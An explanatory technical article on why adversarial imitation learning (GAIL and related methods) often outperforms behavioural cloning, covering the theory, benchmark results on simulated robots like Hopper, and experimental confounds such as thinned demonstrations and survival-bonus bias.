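# Why adversarial imitation learning often outperforms behavioural cloning

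## What do behavioural cloning and adversarial imitation each do?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from records of an expert doing it, without being scored on its own performance. The expert can be a person, though in research it is often another program that already does the task well. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) divides the methods that learn from records of both situations and actions into two main families. Behavioural cloning (BC) trains the program to predict the expert's action from the situation. Adversarial imitation learning (AIL) uses the same records but also lets the program practise, and trains it until a classifier can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. With few records, AIL often does much better, sometimes matching the expert from a single recorded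 episode on tasks where BC fails. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some of which conflict, mostly over their assumptions.

### The decision problem

A standard test case is *Hopper*, a simulated one-legged robot in Gymnasium, a widely used library of practice environments. The robot has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, moves in two dimensions, and has to hop forward without falling. At every step the simulator outputs 11 numbers describing the positions and speeds of the body parts, and the controller returns three numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torques at the joints. An episode lasts at most 1000 steps, but by default Gymnasium ends it sooner if the robot becomes "unhealthy", which roughly means that it has tilted or dropped too far.

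The 11 numbers are the state $s$, and the three torques are the action $a$. The transition function $P(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state, and for Hopper it is the simulated physics. A reward $r(s,a)$ scores each step; Hopper's reward is mostly for forward speed and staying up. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Theoretical work often allows a different policy at each step, written $\pi_h$ for step $h$. A rollout is an episode in which the learner acts with its own policy. A demonstration is an episode that the expert has recorded, and $N$ is the number of demonstrations.

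The value of a policy is its expected total reward,

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big),$$

and the imitation gap is the expert's value minus the learner's, $V(\pi^E)-V(\pi)$, usually averaged over the luck of which demonstrations the expert happened to record. The reward appears in this definition, but the learner never observes it. Only the experimenter does, when the time comes to measure the result. Some papers have no fixed horizon and instead multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, for a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ then plays the part of $H$.

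### Behavioural cloning

BC picks the policy under which the recorded episodes were most probable. The probability of one demonstration is a long product, with a factor for the starting state, a factor for each transition, and a factor $\pi(a\mid s)$ for each recorded action. A logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting and transition terms are the same for every candidate policy, so they drop out of the comparison. What remains, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, set it out, is

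$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{h=1}^{H}\ \sum_{(s_h,a_h)\in\mathcal{D}}\log \pi_h(a_h\mid s_h),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations. This is ordinary supervised learning. For Hopper, a neural network takes in 11 numbers and puts out three, and training moves its output towards the torques that the expert applied.

Because the transitions drop out, BC needs no simulator and no robot, but its objective also takes no account of what an action leads to. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) describes this as a mismatch between two averages. BC minimises the learner's error averaged over the states the expert visits, whereas performance depends on the error averaged over the states the learner itself will visit. The two averages agree only as long as the learner stays where the expert went, which is why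 small errors can compound.

When a problem has few enough states to list in a table, BC copies the expert's action frequencies in each state that appears in the expert's data. If the expert went left in three of four recorded visits to a state, the clone goes left there with probability 3/4. The policy's choices in states missing from the data don't affect the likelihood, so the usual convention is to give every action there equal probability.

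A small example from Xu and colleagues illustrates this. Each episode lasts two steps and starts in one of two good states with equal probability. The expert's action earns a reward of 1 and keeps the learner among the good states. The other action earns nothing and leads to a bad state with no exit and no further reward. Suppose the expert has recorded two episodes, both starting in the first good state. BC then has no information about what to do in the second good state at the first step, so it takes the wrong action there half the time. This error occurs in a quarter of all episodes and forfeits both rewards, so the imitation gap is 0.5 out of a possible 2.

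Unlike the states in this table, Hopper's states are continuous, so practically every state the robot meets is new, and BC works only because the network generalises from similar states. This can work well, but if the torso tilts further than the expert ever let it tilt, the network still produces three torques, and the training objective does not constrain them to be sensible.

### The state-action distribution

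AIL compares the two policies through a different object, the state-action distribution, which many papers call the occupancy measure. Write $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ for the probability that a learner with policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. It follows from the step before:

$$d^\pi_h(s,a)=\pi_h(a\mid s)\sum_{s',a'}d^\pi_{h-1}(s',a')\,P_{h-1}(s\mid s',a').$$

The distribution at step 500 therefore depends on the physics and on every choice the policy made in steps 1 to 499. If a Hopper policy falls at step 50 in half its episodes, and a fallen robot stays down, half of the probability at every later step is on fallen states. Discounted problems have one distribution for the whole episode, which *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) defines as the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair. It therefore sums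 to $1/(1-\gamma)$ rather than 1.

The expected reward at step $h$ is the average of $r_h$ over all the pairs in which the learner might find itself, each weighted by its probability. Summing over the steps gives

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a} d^\pi_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a).$$

This identity is elementary, and a good deal rests on it. Write it once for the expert and once for the learner, and subtract:

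$$V(\pi^E)-V(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}\big(d^{\pi^E}_h(s,a)-d^\pi_h(s,a)\big)\,r_h(s,a).$$

If the two distributions are equal, the right-hand side is zero for every $r$. A learner that matches the expert's state-action distribution therefore earns the expert's return under every reward function, including the true one, which it never observed. If the match is only approximate and rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, the gap is at most half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. The argument assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action (and the step). It doesn't cover a bonus for alternating long and short hops, unless the state includes the length of the last hop.

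Matching the distribution also determines the policy, which Syed and colleagues show can be recovered by division, $\pi(a\mid s)=d(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d(s,a')$. In a state with no visits the ratio is 0/0 and the policy is undetermined, but this does no harm because the learner never gets there. A perfect match of distributions and a perfect clone therefore produce the same behaviour. A small error in BC is a slightly wrong action in a state from the demonstrations, whereas in AIL it is a slightly wrong frequency of state-action pairs. A learner that drifts to states the expert never visits has the frequencies wrong even if its actions in the expert's states are nearly perfect.

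### From matching features to a game

Matching how often things happen is an older idea than the adversarial methods. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the expert's unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a car has just hit something and which lane it is in. A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature over an episode. If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, its value is within ε of the expert's for any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

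Their algorithm alternates between guessing a reward and finding the best policy for it. In each round, it finds the reward weights under which the expert outperforms all the policies found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights by reinforcement learning (trial-and-error or planning methods that optimise a known reward) and adds that policy to the collection. It stops once the margin falls below ε. The guarantee concerns only performance, so the last guess need not resemble the expert's real reward. The method therefore differs from inverse reinforcement learning in the strict sense, which aims to recover the reward itself.

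Abbeel and Ng also made an early comparison with cloning. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, their method needed far fewer demonstrations than a learner that copied the expert in familiar states and acted at random elsewhere, which is essentially tabular BC. The comparison somewhat favoured their method because, unlike the copier, it had features for the 64 regions on which the reward depended and an exact solver for the grid.

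In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, turned the alternation into an explicit two-player game:

$$\max_{\psi}\ \min_{w}\ \big(w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\big).$$

Here $\mu$ stands for feature expectations, and $\mu_E$ for the expert's. One player chooses $\psi$, a random mixture of policies, and the other chooses the reward weights $w$ under which the learner does worst relative to the expert. Syed and Schapire's algorithm shifts weight each round towards the features on which the learner lags behind the expert. With $k$ features, the number of rounds grows with $\log k$, compared with $k\log k$ for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Because Syed and Schapire also assumed that all the weights are positive, so that more of each feature is always better, their learner can outperform the expert. Methods that only match a distribution are not designed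 to do this.

Both algorithms need someone to choose good features, and both solve a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round. Abbeel and Ng noted that if there is one feature for every state-action pair, any reward is a weighted sum of features. The feature expectations are then the state-action distribution. This would remove the need to choose features, but no one can list every pair for a robot with continuous states.

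*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) presented a way to avoid both difficulties. Ho and Ermon proved that inferring a reward from the expert and then optimising a policy for it amounts to minimising a distance between the learner's and the expert's state-action distributions, minus a term for the policy's randomness. The penalty on candidate rewards determines which distance is minimised. With no penalty, the learner must match the demonstrations exactly. This is a poor aim when the data are finite, because the learner would have to avoid every state-action pair missing from the demonstrations, including most of those the expert might visit. Restricting rewards to weighted sums of a few features gives the older algorithms, which can miss differences in behaviour that the features do not capture. Ho and Ermon chose a penalty between these two extremes, which led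 them to use a classifier.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Their algorithm, GAIL, borrows its form from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second learns to separate them from real ones. In GAIL the policy takes the place of the image generator. The second network, the discriminator $D(s,a)$, takes in one state-action pair and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the pair came from the learner. (Many later papers swap the labels, so that a high output means the expert.) The objective is

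$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{D}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big(\log D(s,a)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi^E}\big(\log(1-D(s,a))\big)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Ent}(\pi),$$

where $\mathrm{Ent}(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its actions are, and $\lambda\ge 0$ sets how much that randomness counts. Ho and Ermon left the entropy term out on all but one of their tasks. On Hopper, training goes as follows.

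1. The learner rolls out its current policy in the simulator and stores the state-action pairs. An untrained robot topples almost at once, so at first these are mostly pairs from a fall.
2. The discriminator takes a gradient step that raises its output on the learner's new pairs and lowers it on the expert's recorded pairs.
3. The discriminator's output becomes a reward, $-\log D(s,a)$. A pair that it assigns to the learner with probability 0.9 earns about 0.11. A pair at 0.5 earns 0.69, and one at 0.1 earns 2.3.
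4. The policy takes one step of reinforcement learning on this reward. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update, since the estimates are noisy. The update credits each action with the reward that came after it as well as its own, so a torque that keeps the robot in expert-like states for the next hundred steps scores well.
5. The cycle starts again with fresh rollouts. The reward has changed too, because the discriminator has.

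Step 4 differs most from BC. The learner gets a score for each state it reaches, instead of being told which torque to apply in a given state. It has to find out by practice which torques lead to high-scoring states.

For a fixed policy, the optimal discriminator outputs $d^\pi/(d^\pi+d^{\pi^E})$, the learner's share of the visits to each state-action pair. Substituting this into the objective gives, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's and expert's distributions, which is zero only when they are equal. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still describes GAIL as minimising this divergence minus the entropy term. At the optimum with $\lambda=0$, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so every pair has the same reward.

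In practice, the learner's state-action pairs in a continuous space almost never exactly match the recorded ones, so a discriminator with unlimited capacity could memorise the demonstrations and always tell the two sets apart. To be useful to the policy, the discriminator must be too limited to do this, so that it has to group nearby pairs together. AIL therefore depends on a network's ability to generalise, as BC does, but in AIL that network scores behaviour instead of producing it.

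GAIL is one member of a family, and the members differ mainly in how they measure the difference between distributions. Xu and colleagues study a version that is easier to analyse, which they call TV-AIL. It minimises the total absolute difference at each step:

$$\min_\pi\ \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}\big|\,d^\pi_h(s,a)-\hat d^{\,\pi^E}_h(s,a)\,\big|.$$

The hat marks an estimate, which is the fraction of the $N$ demonstrations that contain the pair at that step. This version also has an adversarial form, whose discriminator takes values between −1 and 1.

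### What each method has to work with

BC needs only the recordings, while AIL also needs an environment to practise in. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross and colleagues introduced, needs both of these and an interactive expert. It trains a first policy on demonstrations, runs that policy, has the expert give the right action for each state the policy reached, adds the answers to the data, and retrains on everything collected so far. If a Hopper started to topple, the expert's answers would add examples of how to recover to the data.

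| Method | Recorded demonstrations | Own rollouts | Expert's answers in states the learner reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | yes | no | no |
| AIL, for example GAIL | yes | yes | no |
| DAgger | yes | yes | yes |

None of the three has access to the true reward. The middle row describes the usual case, but there are exceptions. Of the seven adversarial methods that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list, one trains from fixed data without interaction. Theorists often assume that the learner knows the transition function exactly and can compute $d^\pi$ without rollouts.

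GAIL needs a lot of practice in the simulator. Ho and Ermon report that it took about as many steps as training the expert from the true reward, and they suggest starting from a cloned policy to reduce that number. They also note that GAIL has to explore at random to discover which actions bring it closer to the expert, while DAgger can query the expert for those actions.

DAgger's advantage over BC would come from the new information the expert supplies at every round. AIL gets only the same $N$ demonstrations from the expert as BC, and its rollouts provide information only about the environment. Any advantage AIL has over BC has to come from that information, from the different way of scoring errors, or from incidental differences in how people train and test the two methods.

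With unlimited demonstrations and a perfect learner, AIL would have no advantage over BC. BC's frequencies would converge to the expert's in every state the expert visits, and a learner that matched the expert's state-action distribution exactly would, by the division formula, have the same policy in those states. Xu and colleagues also observe that both principles lead to the expert's policy when demonstrations are infinite but differ when they are finite. A network that cannot represent the expert's policy, or whose training stops short of the best fit, leaves some error even with unlimited data. The comparison between BC and AIL is therefore about which errors each method makes with finite data and imperfect learners.

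## How large is the gap in experiments, and how much of it comes from the set-up?

Published results range from adversarial imitation learning leading by nearly the expert's entire score to behavioural cloning leading slightly. Most of these results come from simulated robots such as Hopper. The gap depends on the number of demonstrations, the length of the episodes, and how researchers prepare the data and train the two learners.

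### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks. For each task, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning on the true reward, recorded some of its episodes, and gave BC and GAIL the same recordings and policy networks of the same size. Five of the tasks involve locomotion: Hopper, the two-legged Walker and HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant, and Humanoid. Reacher is a two-jointed arm that has to touch a target, and Cartpole is a cart that has to balance a pole. The table gives each learner's average total reward on these seven tasks, first with the fewest demonstrations they tried and then with the most.

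| Task | Demonstrations | BC | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 → 10 | 72 → 177 | 200 → 200 | 200 |
| Hopper | 4 → 25 | 51 → 3384 | 3614 → 3561 | 3571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 → 25 | −494 → 3719 | 4516 → 4840 | 4463 |
| Walker | 4 → 25 | 32 → 1599 | 4878 → 6832 | 6717 |
| Ant | 4 → 25 | 1612 → 3236 | 3187 → 4133 | 4228 |
| Humanoid | 80 → 240 | 1397 → 5661 | 10,201 → 10,362 | 9575 |
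| Reacher | 4 → 18 | −11.0 → −4.8 | −67.2 → −8.3 | −4.1 |

With the smallest data set, GAIL equalled or slightly exceeded the expert's score on four of these seven tasks and reached about three quarters of it on Walker and Ant. BC came close to the expert on Hopper only with 25 demonstrations, and on Humanoid it still scored below 60% of the expert's score with 240 demonstrations.

On Reacher, by contrast, BC did better than GAIL with four demonstrations and with 18, and the two were level with 11. With four, BC was already fairly close to the expert, while GAIL did worse than a policy that acts at random, which scores about −43.

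BC's scores also vary erratically. On Walker, it scored 5947 with 11 demonstrations and 1264 with 18. Each locomotion score is an average over 50 episodes, apparently all from one trained policy, so chance in a single training run affects the score.

Each of these demonstrations contains only about 50 state-action pairs, although a locomotion episode can last 1000 steps. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) copies this set-up and describes it as keeping every 20th step, with a random starting point. Four demonstrations therefore provide about 200 pairs, spread over four episodes. BC trained on even fewer, because Ho and Ermon set aside 30% of its pairs to decide when to stop training.

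### More demonstrations and longer episodes

Xu and colleagues measured how the gap on Hopper changes with the number of demonstrations and with the horizon, using TV-AIL as the adversarial method. Their figures are imitation gaps, so lower is better, and a negative number means that the learner slightly outperformed the expert. Each is an average over five runs. With episodes of 1000 steps, the results were:

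| Demonstrations | BC | TV-AIL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2543 | 33 |
| 4 | 2885 | 6 |
| 7 | 2225 | −16 |
| 10 | 1397 | 7 |

TV-AIL matched the expert with a single demonstration. BC did a little worse with four demonstrations than with one, and with ten it was still about 1400 points below the expert.

With one demonstration and a varying horizon, they were:

| Horizon | BC | TV-AIL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 16 |
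| 500 | 571 | −6 |
| 1000 | 2543 | 33 |
| 2000 | 6241 | −32 |

At 100 steps, BC is ahead of TV-AIL by 13 points, less than the standard deviation of TV-AIL's result across runs, so the two are nearly tied. At 1000 steps, BC earns less than half of the expert's reward.

Ho and Ermon's Hopper expert earned about 3.5 points a step. If the expert here earned a similar amount, the clone scored roughly 1200 at a horizon of 500, 950 at 1000 and 750 at 2000. The score varies much less than the horizon, which suggests that the clone typically walked for a few hundred steps and then fell. The expert keeps earning points after the clone falls, so the gap grows with the horizon. An experimenter who stopped every episode at 100 steps would rarely see the fall and might conclude that BC works well.

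### A recent test with 64 demonstrations

More data does not always close the gap. In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) gave each learner 64 demonstrations per task. They tested BC, GAIL, OPT-AIL (a 2024 adversarial method with theoretical guarantees) and their own MB-AIL, which learns a model of the dynamics and trains its policy on episodes that the model generates. The scores are average total rewards over three training runs.

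| Task | BC | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2857 | 3212 | 3439 | 3451 | 3609 |
| Walker2d | 2697 | 3777 | 4238 | 4170 | 4637 |
| Humanoid | 343 | 1614 | 2014 | 5816 | 5885 |

BC reached 79% of the expert's score on Hopper, 58% on Walker2d and 6% on Humanoid. All three adversarial methods beat BC on every task, but on Humanoid, MB-AIL's lead over GAIL is more than three times GAIL's lead over BC. GAIL had matched the expert on an older version of Humanoid in 2016, after 75 million steps of practice, so its low score here may have as much to do with the implementation or the amount of practice as with the method.

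### Practice in the environment

GAIL learned Hopper from as few as 200 recorded state-action pairs, but it also took 25 million steps of practice in the simulator. If both kinds of data counted equally, BC would need far less data. Park and Yang (2022), in *Model-based Offline Imitation Learning with Non-expert Data*, argue that AIL succeeds with few demonstrations simply because such practice provides information about the dynamics, and that earlier research wrongly credited the form of the training objective.

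How much the learner practises seems to matter less than whether it practises at all. Kostrikov and colleagues' method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), reuses old rollouts and scored about as well as GAIL with about a tenth of the steps. Li, Zhou and Zhang report that on Hopper, OPT-AIL needed about 210,000 steps to reach its best performance and MB-AIL about 60,000, though both had many more demonstrations than GAIL did in 2016.

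AIL's advantage over BC appears to vanish if the learner gets no practice at all. ValueDice, an adversarial method that Kostrikov and others introduced in 2020, can learn from the recorded pairs alone. In that setting it outperformed BC from a single demonstration, which seemed to show that distribution matching helps even without rollouts. *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the result and disputed that conclusion, arguing that without rollouts, ValueDice's objective gives the policy no guidance in states outside the demonstrations.

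They proved this for TV-AIL's objective in a tabular problem with a finite horizon and one demonstration. If the learner can optimise only over recorded states, BC's policy is the unique optimum. For ValueDice itself, they proved only that BC's policy is one of the optima when the discount factor is zero. They also measured BC's training error while ValueDice was learning on the robot tasks, and concluded that the two methods are closely related there too. The proofs cover special cases, but their reasoning depends on little besides the absence of rollouts.

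Practice in the environment was not enough either; the learner also needed a good way of comparing its rollouts with the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon gave the same amount of environment interaction to two older methods that match the expert's feature expectations, one based on Abbeel and Ng and the other on Syed and Schapire. On Hopper with four demonstrations, these scored 3572 and 3065, while BC scored 51. On Ant, both did worse than random actions at every dataset size, and BC beat them easily.

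Park and Yang's own method shows that the learner can practise outside the real environment. They trained a model of the dynamics on recordings of mediocre behaviour, which are often easy to collect, and then ran adversarial training inside the model. With few expert demonstrations, this outperformed BC in all their tests. BC could not use the mediocre recordings in this comparison, so the result supports their claim that the extra information matters.

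### Thinned demonstrations

Kostrikov and colleagues write that the purpose of thinning the demonstrations was to make imitation harder, and that BC is competitive with GAIL when the demonstrations are complete. Thinning then became standard. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, also kept only every 20th pair, citing earlier work. Much of the literature on AIL has therefore left out complete demonstrations, with which BC does well.

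Thinning should hurt BC more than AIL for two reasons. First, BC's policy network learns only from the recorded pairs, and thinning removes 95% of them. Second, thinning breaks up the sequence. In a simulator without randomness, where every episode starts in almost the same position, a clone that accurately copies a complete episode will pass through nearly the same states in the same order, so it has a recorded action from a nearby state at every step. After thinning, it has to interpolate for 19 steps out of 20. AIL loses the same pairs, but it can fill in the missing steps by practice, since the physics limits how a robot can get from one recorded state to the next. Varying the spacing of the pairs while keeping their number fixed would separate the two effects.

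Li, Xu and colleagues report that with one complete demonstration of a locomotion task, a properly regularised BC policy nearly matches the expert. They attribute this to the benchmark tasks, which have deterministic transitions and a narrow range of starting states, and they even say that BC has no compounding errors on such tasks. ValueDice also did well with complete demonstrations, but it failed on thinned ones, where GAIL and DAC outperformed it. This fits the view that ValueDice's earlier success came from its resemblance to BC.

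These findings are hard to reconcile with the Hopper tables of Xu and colleagues, in which BC trained on one demonstration falls about 2500 points short. The same four researchers wrote both papers and published them within months of each other. Both results can be right only if the experiments differed in how the researchers prepared the data or trained the clone. The amount of information in "one demonstration" evidently varies, and a comparison that reports only the number of demonstrations omits details that can decide the outcome.

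Reacher, the task on which BC won in 2016, also fits this account. A Reacher episode lasts only 50 steps, so a demonstration of about 50 pairs covers the whole episode. But the short horizon would also help BC, as it does on Hopper at 100 steps. Ho and Ermon's results can't separate the effect of complete demonstrations from that of the short horizon.

Li, Zhou and Zhang do not say whether they thinned their 64 demonstrations. If they kept every step, BC had tens of thousands of state-action pairs for each task, and its 79% on Hopper looks surprisingly low compared with what Li, Xu and colleagues got from a single complete episode.

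### Rewards for staying alive

GAIL's reward is never negative, and on Hopper a fall ends the episode, so the learner stops collecting reward. This creates an incentive to stay upright, which is a large part of the task, regardless of what the discriminator has learned. Kostrikov and colleagues call this incentive an implicit survival bonus.

One experiment tested the effect of a survival bonus alone by replacing the discriminator with an untrained one that always output 0.5. Every state-action pair then earned the same reward of 0.69, and the demonstrations played no part in training. The learner still scored around 1000 on Hopper, which was more than BC and about a third of the expert's score. Hopper's true reward includes one point for every step that the robot stays up, so a robot that stood still for the whole episode would score about as much. Some of the measured gap on Hopper could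 therefore arise without any imitation, although the survival bonus alone leaves the learner far short of the expert.

The usual correction, as in DAC, is to add a final state that the robot enters when an episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator learns a reward for this state, which would otherwise be zero. Reaching it early earns a low reward if the expert rarely falls, because the behaviour looks unlike the expert's, but a high reward if the expert finishes quickly by completing the task.

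Orsini and colleagues compared several reward formulas with and without this correction. Without it, the always-positive formula did much better than the others on tasks where episodes can end early. They took this as a sign that much of the learning came from reward bias. The correction removed that advantage, and a formula that can give both positive and negative rewards then did best on every task with computer-generated demonstrations. DAC, which includes the correction, scored similarly to GAIL on the locomotion tasks, so AIL does not need the bias to do well.

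HalfCheetah episodes always have the same length, so none of the gap there between BC and GAIL can come from surviving longer. With four demonstrations, BC scored −494 and GAIL scored 4516, about the same as the expert.

On tasks where the learner should finish quickly, the same bias works against AIL. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, which ends the episode. Another policy goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. With an ideal discriminator trained on these two routes, the reward is zero for the step back, 0.69 for each step from 1 to 2, and 1.10 for the final step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour earns about 2.4 in total and the direct route about 1.8, so the learner prefers the detour.

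They found the same problem on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. With GAIL's reward and no correction, the learner failed completely despite 600 full human demonstrations, while DAC learned the tasks. A comparison on tasks like these could make AIL look worse than it is, just as Hopper can make it look better.

### How well researchers train the clone

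A neural network trained on few examples can fit them closely and still behave badly on inputs between them. ValueDice's original implementation reduced this overfitting with orthogonal regularisation, a constraint on the network's weights. Li, Xu and colleagues also regularised BC, using weight decay, which penalises large weights, and BC then came nearly as close to the expert as ValueDice did. They also found that BC did clearly worse when the same hidden layers produced both an action and an estimate of how much actions vary. Regularisation and the shared layers together account for most of ValueDice's reported lead, and neither is related to the difference between cloning and distribution matching.

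The network's size can matter just as much. In Li, Zhou and Zhang's experiments, BC used a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, while MB-AIL's policy had layers of 512 units according to one part of the paper and 1024 according to another. When they cut MB-AIL's layers to 256 units, its score fell from 4170 to 705. The 4170 matches MB-AIL's result on Walker2d, where BC scored 2697 with 256 units. If the test was run on Walker2d, BC did much better than MB-AIL at equal width. This doesn't show that BC is the better method, but part of the gap in their table could come from the choice of network, and a larger network might have improved BC too.

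Overfitting does not always hurt BC. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) describes a pattern that practitioners often see in robot manipulation, where BC's performance keeps improving as the network increasingly overfits. Park and Levine reproduced this and other puzzles with scripted demonstrations designed to resemble human ones. Ho and Ermon stopped training their clones when the error on held-out pairs stopped falling, which may have been too early if the same pattern held on their tasks. Weight decay helped on locomotion with one demonstration, so the best way to train a clone probably differs between tasks.

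AIL requires at least as much care. Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents to compare over 50 design choices on ten tasks. The scaling of the network's inputs often affected performance more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm, and the same scaling could help on one task and hurt on another. A discriminator without built-in regularisation worked best with a learning rate at least a hundred times lower than the policy's. Starting from a cloned policy, as Ho and Ermon had suggested, helped very little. The cloned policy began well but deteriorated quickly, because the discriminator and the network that estimated future rewards were still untrained.

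Orsini and colleagues ranked all these settings by the true reward, which an imitation learner is not supposed to have. That is reasonable for a study of which settings matter, but a user with only demonstrations couldn't choose settings this way. Benchmark scores that depend on this tuning may therefore overstate how well AIL would work in practice.

### Human demonstrations and manipulation

In nearly all of the locomotion tests, the expert was another trained program. Unlike these programs, people pause to think and may take different actions in the same situation. Orsini and colleagues tested how this affects AIL on two tasks with a simulated five-fingered hand, opening a door and hammering a nail, for which they had both human and computer-generated demonstrations. The people could end an episode when they thought they had finished, but the learner always had to act for 200 steps, so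 it may have been unable to match the human state-action distribution exactly.

The best settings depended on whether the demonstrations came from humans or a computer. With human data, GAIL's original reward outperformed the formula that had done best on computer-generated data, and the discriminator needed more regularisation. The discriminator also worked better when it was given only states, without the recorded actions. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this was because the learner had to make similar movements at a different speed. They concluded that computer-generated demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, but warned that two tasks are too few for general conclusions.

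BC also has trouble with human data. According to the survey *Dexterous Manipulation through Imitation Learning* (2025), BC performs well on relatively simple tasks such as pushing and grasping, but has difficulty when the demonstrations contain several different ways of acting in the same state. If some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others pass it on the right, a clone that averages them will drive into it. One remedy in the survey is to add a diffusion model, a generative model that can represent several distinct good actions. Park and Levine note that many cloned policies also fail completely without action chunking, in which the policy commits to a short sequence of actions at a time.

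These forms of BC are much stronger than the small networks used in most of the locomotion comparisons. Direct tests of them against AIL on manipulation tasks with human demonstrations are hard to find, so we can't assume that the gap on Hopper carries over to those tasks.

### What survives these checks

Training a well-regularised clone on complete demonstrations seems to remove most of the gap on the standard locomotion tasks. The gap on thinned demonstrations is harder to attribute to the set-up. GAIL matched the expert from about 200 scattered pairs on HalfCheetah, which has no survival bonus, and DAC performed well on the other tasks after correcting for that bonus. Better regularisation might narrow this gap, but Li, Xu and colleagues trained their near-expert clones on complete demonstrations.

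Data can also be sparse without artificial thinning. If starting positions vary widely, or the environment is random, even a complete recording covers only a small part of the situations the learner will meet. The locomotion benchmarks hardly test this, but Xu and colleagues found a very large gap on a small constructed problem with random transitions. Both learners used tables instead of neural networks, so neither poor regularisation nor network size could have caused the gap.

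The remaining gap therefore depends on the demonstrations giving no guidance in many of the states the learner will reach, and on AIL having access to the environment or a good model of it. There is little evidence that AIL outperforms a well-trained behavioural cloning policy when the demonstrations already cover those states, as a complete Hopper episode nearly does, or when AIL has no such access.

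## Why do small errors grow in behavioural cloning?

The oldest explanation for BC's failures is that its mistakes compound. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) illustrates this with a car in a video game. A person drives the course, and a linear model learns to predict the steering angle from the picture on the screen. The model's error on held-out pictures is close to its error on the training pictures, so overfitting is not the problem. Yet the car fails three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra data fixes this. When the model steers slightly differently from the person, the car drifts from the middle of the road. The screen then shows a view that is very rare in the training data, so the model is more likely to make another error, which takes the car even closer to the edge.

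*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a clone errs at a rate of ε per step in the states the expert visits, its imitation gap over $H$ steps is at most $H^2\varepsilon$. A classifier with the same error rate makes $H\varepsilon$ mistakes on average when labelling $H$ unrelated photographs, so compounding can make the effect of errors up to $H$ times larger.

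### Deriving the bound

Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, and the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_h$ be the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's in a state the expert visits at step $h$, and let ε be the average of $\varepsilon_h$ over all steps. We can estimate ε from held-out demonstrations.

The derivation needs one more quantity. Write $Q^\pi_h(s,a)$ for the expected total reward from step $h$ to the end of the episode if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and follows the policy $\pi$ from then on. The performance difference lemma, which Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, trace to Howard in 1960 and to Kakade and Langford in 2002, breaks the imitation gap down into single decisions. One form of it is

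$$V(\pi^E)-V(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi^E}_h}\Big(Q^{\pi}_h\big(s,\pi^E_h(s)\big)-Q^{\pi}_h\big(s,\pi_h(s)\big)\Big),$$

where $s\sim d^{\pi^E}_h$ means that $s$ is a state the expert visits at step $h$.

The proof uses a series of hybrid policies. Hybrid $h$ follows the expert for the first $h$ steps and the clone for the rest, so hybrid 0 is the clone and hybrid $H$ is the expert. Hybrids $h-1$ and $h$ both follow the expert for the first $h-1$ steps, so they reach step $h$ with the same distribution of states. At step $h$, hybrid $h-1$ takes the clone's action and hybrid $h$ takes the expert's, and afterwards both follow the clone. The value of hybrid $h$ minus the value of hybrid $h-1$ is therefore the term for step $h$ in the sum. Adding up all $H$ differences gives the value of the expert minus the value of the clone, because the values of the hybrids in between cancel.

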